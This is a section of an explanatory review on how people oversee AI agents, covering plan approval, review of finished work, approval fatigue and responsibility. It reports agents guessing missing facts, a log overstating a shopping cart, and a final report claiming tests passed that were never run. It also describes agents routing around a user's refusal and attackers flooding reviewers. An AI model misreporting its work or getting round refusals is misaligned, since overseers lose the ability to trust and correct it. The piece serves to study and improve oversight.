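Mozannar and colleagues also observed 12 people using the system for an hour each. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing tuna recipes from a website, and working out whether a family should buy annual passes to an aquarium. Many edited the plans to add their own preferences. Participants wanted to approve payments, but half thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to the shopping cart. Four wanted another option besides accepting or rejecting an action, such as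 suggesting a different one.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports task outcomes from what appear to be the same sessions. With a person involved, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium comparisons were wrong. In six of the comparisons, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. In the wrong pizza order, the log listed three items in the cart when there were two, and the user believed the log.

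Watching the agent helped when people happened to look at the right moment. In one case, the agent assumed that a family lived outside Washington State, which affected the ticket price. Only two people noticed, one because the system asked and the other because they were watching at the time.

### Editing a plan that may be right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest experiment on plan review, in which 248 people used a simulated assistant for everyday jobs such as payments and travel booking. One group could edit the assistant's plan, one could correct its actions during execution, one could do both, and one could do neither. The assistant planned before executing, but the experiment did not test handoffs between separate agents. The table shows the share of correct results on three of the six tasks.

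| Task | Neither | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan was flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| The plan was right and usually worked | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| The plan was right but the assistant chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

One flawed plan put two actions into a single step, which caused the assistant to miss a payment. Editing fixed some runs with this plan, but about nine in ten still failed. On all three tasks with perfect plans, people's edits made the plans worse on average. People also tended to trust flawed plans. On the three tasks with flawed plans, their trust matched the plan's quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and group.

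The itinerary task is the clearest example of how plan approval can miss errors made during execution. The plan correctly included choosing an itinerary, but the assistant usually chose one that didn't match the request. The plan needed no edits, so being able to edit it didn't help. Correcting the assistant during execution helped, but more than three quarters of those runs still failed.

These findings come from older models and from paid participants who earned only a few pence extra for each correct result. People planning their own trip might read more carefully. Even so, they are a reason to use plan approval mainly for goals, limits and preferences, which the user knows best.

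### Finding mistakes in finished work

Many users would rather leave an agent running and check the result later. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well this works by giving 12 people finished Magentic-UI runs with three kinds of summary. People identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because each figure is based on only 23 judgments and the questions differed.

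People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this because it shows that the agent visited the right site but not that it misread the page.

The researchers then added the checklist to the full trace and tested the new interface on another 12 people. Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the old interface to 77%. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that accuracy rose because they wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one. They caught errors faster with the new interface, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6.

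The checklist may have contributed to that false confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand but based it on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green check mark. An interface that relies on an orchestrator's report would have the same weakness.

Experienced programmers catch more of a coding agent's mistakes than beginners do, but they still miss many. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a single coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%. When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the result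 at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those they did only generic things, such as rerunning the supplied example. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero, but another test with only charges would not have. In five cases, people produced evidence of a defect but didn't recognize it.

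A recent success may also make people less careful. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct result came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so the finding is tentative. If it holds up, people will review agents less carefully as the agents become more reliable.

### How people supervise agents in use

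Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and step in when something needs correcting. The Decoder points out that these users don't intervene much more often. The data don't establish how well they supervise, because an interruption doesn't show that the user caught a mistake. In 32% of a sample of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing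 too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the product more from the start.

Anthropic also examined individual tool calls by its business customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't see human review that happened later in a customer's own system. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the figures may not apply to browsing or office work.

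Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Such questions help when the agent recognizes that a request is unclear, but they wouldn't have helped with the hotel price, because the executor treated the $360 as correct.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Neither figure alone shows how carefully users read the prompts or plans, because most commands are probably safe and users can also reject a plan to ask for a change.

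An experiment described in the same post tested attention by replacing one permission prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The comparison probably makes the classifier look better than it is. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic didn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. The company also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval prompts but says it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default instead of manual approval on several Claude Code plans, though the company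 still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and counts weak user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, as when an agent asks to run a setup script without saying what the script will do. Finished work isn't always reviewed either. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44.3% of 230 code changes made by agents had no human reviewer on GitHub before they became part of a project.

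### What orchestration adds

Running executors in parallel increases the number of approval prompts the user receives. If four executors each ask for approval every five minutes, the user gets 48 prompts in an hour. That is close to the point at which Anthropic's testers were refusing only one dangerous command in twenty. Each prompt may also concern a different subtask, so the user has to remember what that executor was supposed to do.

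The prompt may not contain enough information for a good decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the evidence needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. In the hotel example, the charge is on the checkout page, the limit is in the employee's request, and the wrong price is in another executor's report. If the prompt asks only whether to book the room, the employee has to find all three. The orchestrator could show them together if it still had a record of the limit.

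A user's refusal can also fail to stop an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal, even though the user may have objected to the aim and not just the method. In a team of agents, an orchestrator that learned only that a step had failed might give the same job to another executor. The orchestrator therefore needs to know that the user refused and why.

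Long traces make later review slow. Even experts took almost half an hour per failed run, so most users will read the summary instead.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured what agents' final reports leave out, using 5,851 sessions with programming agents. On average, the final report mentioned only about 9% of the agent's actions. Some omission is inevitable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Unsupported claims are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them.

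Reports also tended to resemble the original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. The comparison sorted actions into only six broad types, so it can't show that a particular report was false. But it suggests that a user who approved a plan may later read a report that makes the run look more like that plan than it was. The data cover agents' reports to users, not executors' reports to planners. If executors write similar reports, an orchestrator's summary will be based on those reports.

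### Who is responsible for a delegated action

Suppose the employee approved the hotel plan and then clicked "allow" on a prompt that didn't show the price. The employee gave permission, but the employer may have chosen which actions needed approval, and the vendor designed the prompt and the orchestrator, so each controlled part of what went wrong.

Dissanayake and colleagues argue that giving users final approval doesn't make their responsibility meaningful if they can't evaluate the work. Participants in their study had to answer for code they hadn't written and sometimes didn't understand. The problem could be worse with a team of agents, because one person may have to approve work in several fields.

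*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) divides the work of supporting oversight between developers, who decide what users can see and control, and the organizations that deploy agents. A primer from the Social Science Research Council similarly argues that oversight shouldn't fall only on the individual user. It draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory to list what a user needs: to know the system's limits, see its actions, control them, and be able to intervene in time. The employee with the uninformative prompt lacked a useful view of the system's actions, despite having control over them.

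Dividing responsibility this way is harder when nobody can see the whole system. A record of who approved each action and what the prompt showed them would at least let the user, the employer and the vendor reconstruct the decision.

### Frequent approvals or fewer

One advantage of frequent approvals is that they don't depend on a model to decide what is risky. They also let users reject choices that are safe but unwanted. Some Magentic-UI users preferred more approvals than necessary so that they wouldn't miss an important decision.

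The case against them is that attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending too many actions to a tired reviewer can reduce safety, and that an attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. A simple formula shows what is at stake. If a filter sends a share s of dangerous actions to a person, who refuses each with probability c, the person stops a share

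s·c

of them. Suppose every action needs approval, so s = 1, and the person is tired enough that c = 0.05. The person then stops 5% of the dangerous actions. With a filter that passes on 89% of dangerous actions and few safe ones, the person might stay as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in a session (c = 0.17), and would stop about 15%.

Fewer prompts would triple the detection rate in this example, but 85% of the dangerous actions would still go through. People might look harder at a prompt if they knew a filter had flagged it, but Anthropic didn't test this. For the most harmful actions, such as payments above the employee's limit, it is safer to block by default and make the user take a deliberate step to allow them.

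Where the prompts go also matters. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them. That favors designs that prevent bad actions over those that rely on users to correct them.

The evidence supports asking people for approval less often, as long as each request gives them something they can judge. Plan approval works for checking limits and preferences, while payments, deletions and messages to other people suit a separate confirmation that shows the amount or recipient next to the original request. For reversible work, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests letting the agent finish a logical unit and then showing all its changes at once. A planner-executor system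 could do this at the end of each subtask, before other executors use the result. In the hotel booking, the employee would review the $360 price before anyone paid, though they would still need to see that it excluded tax.
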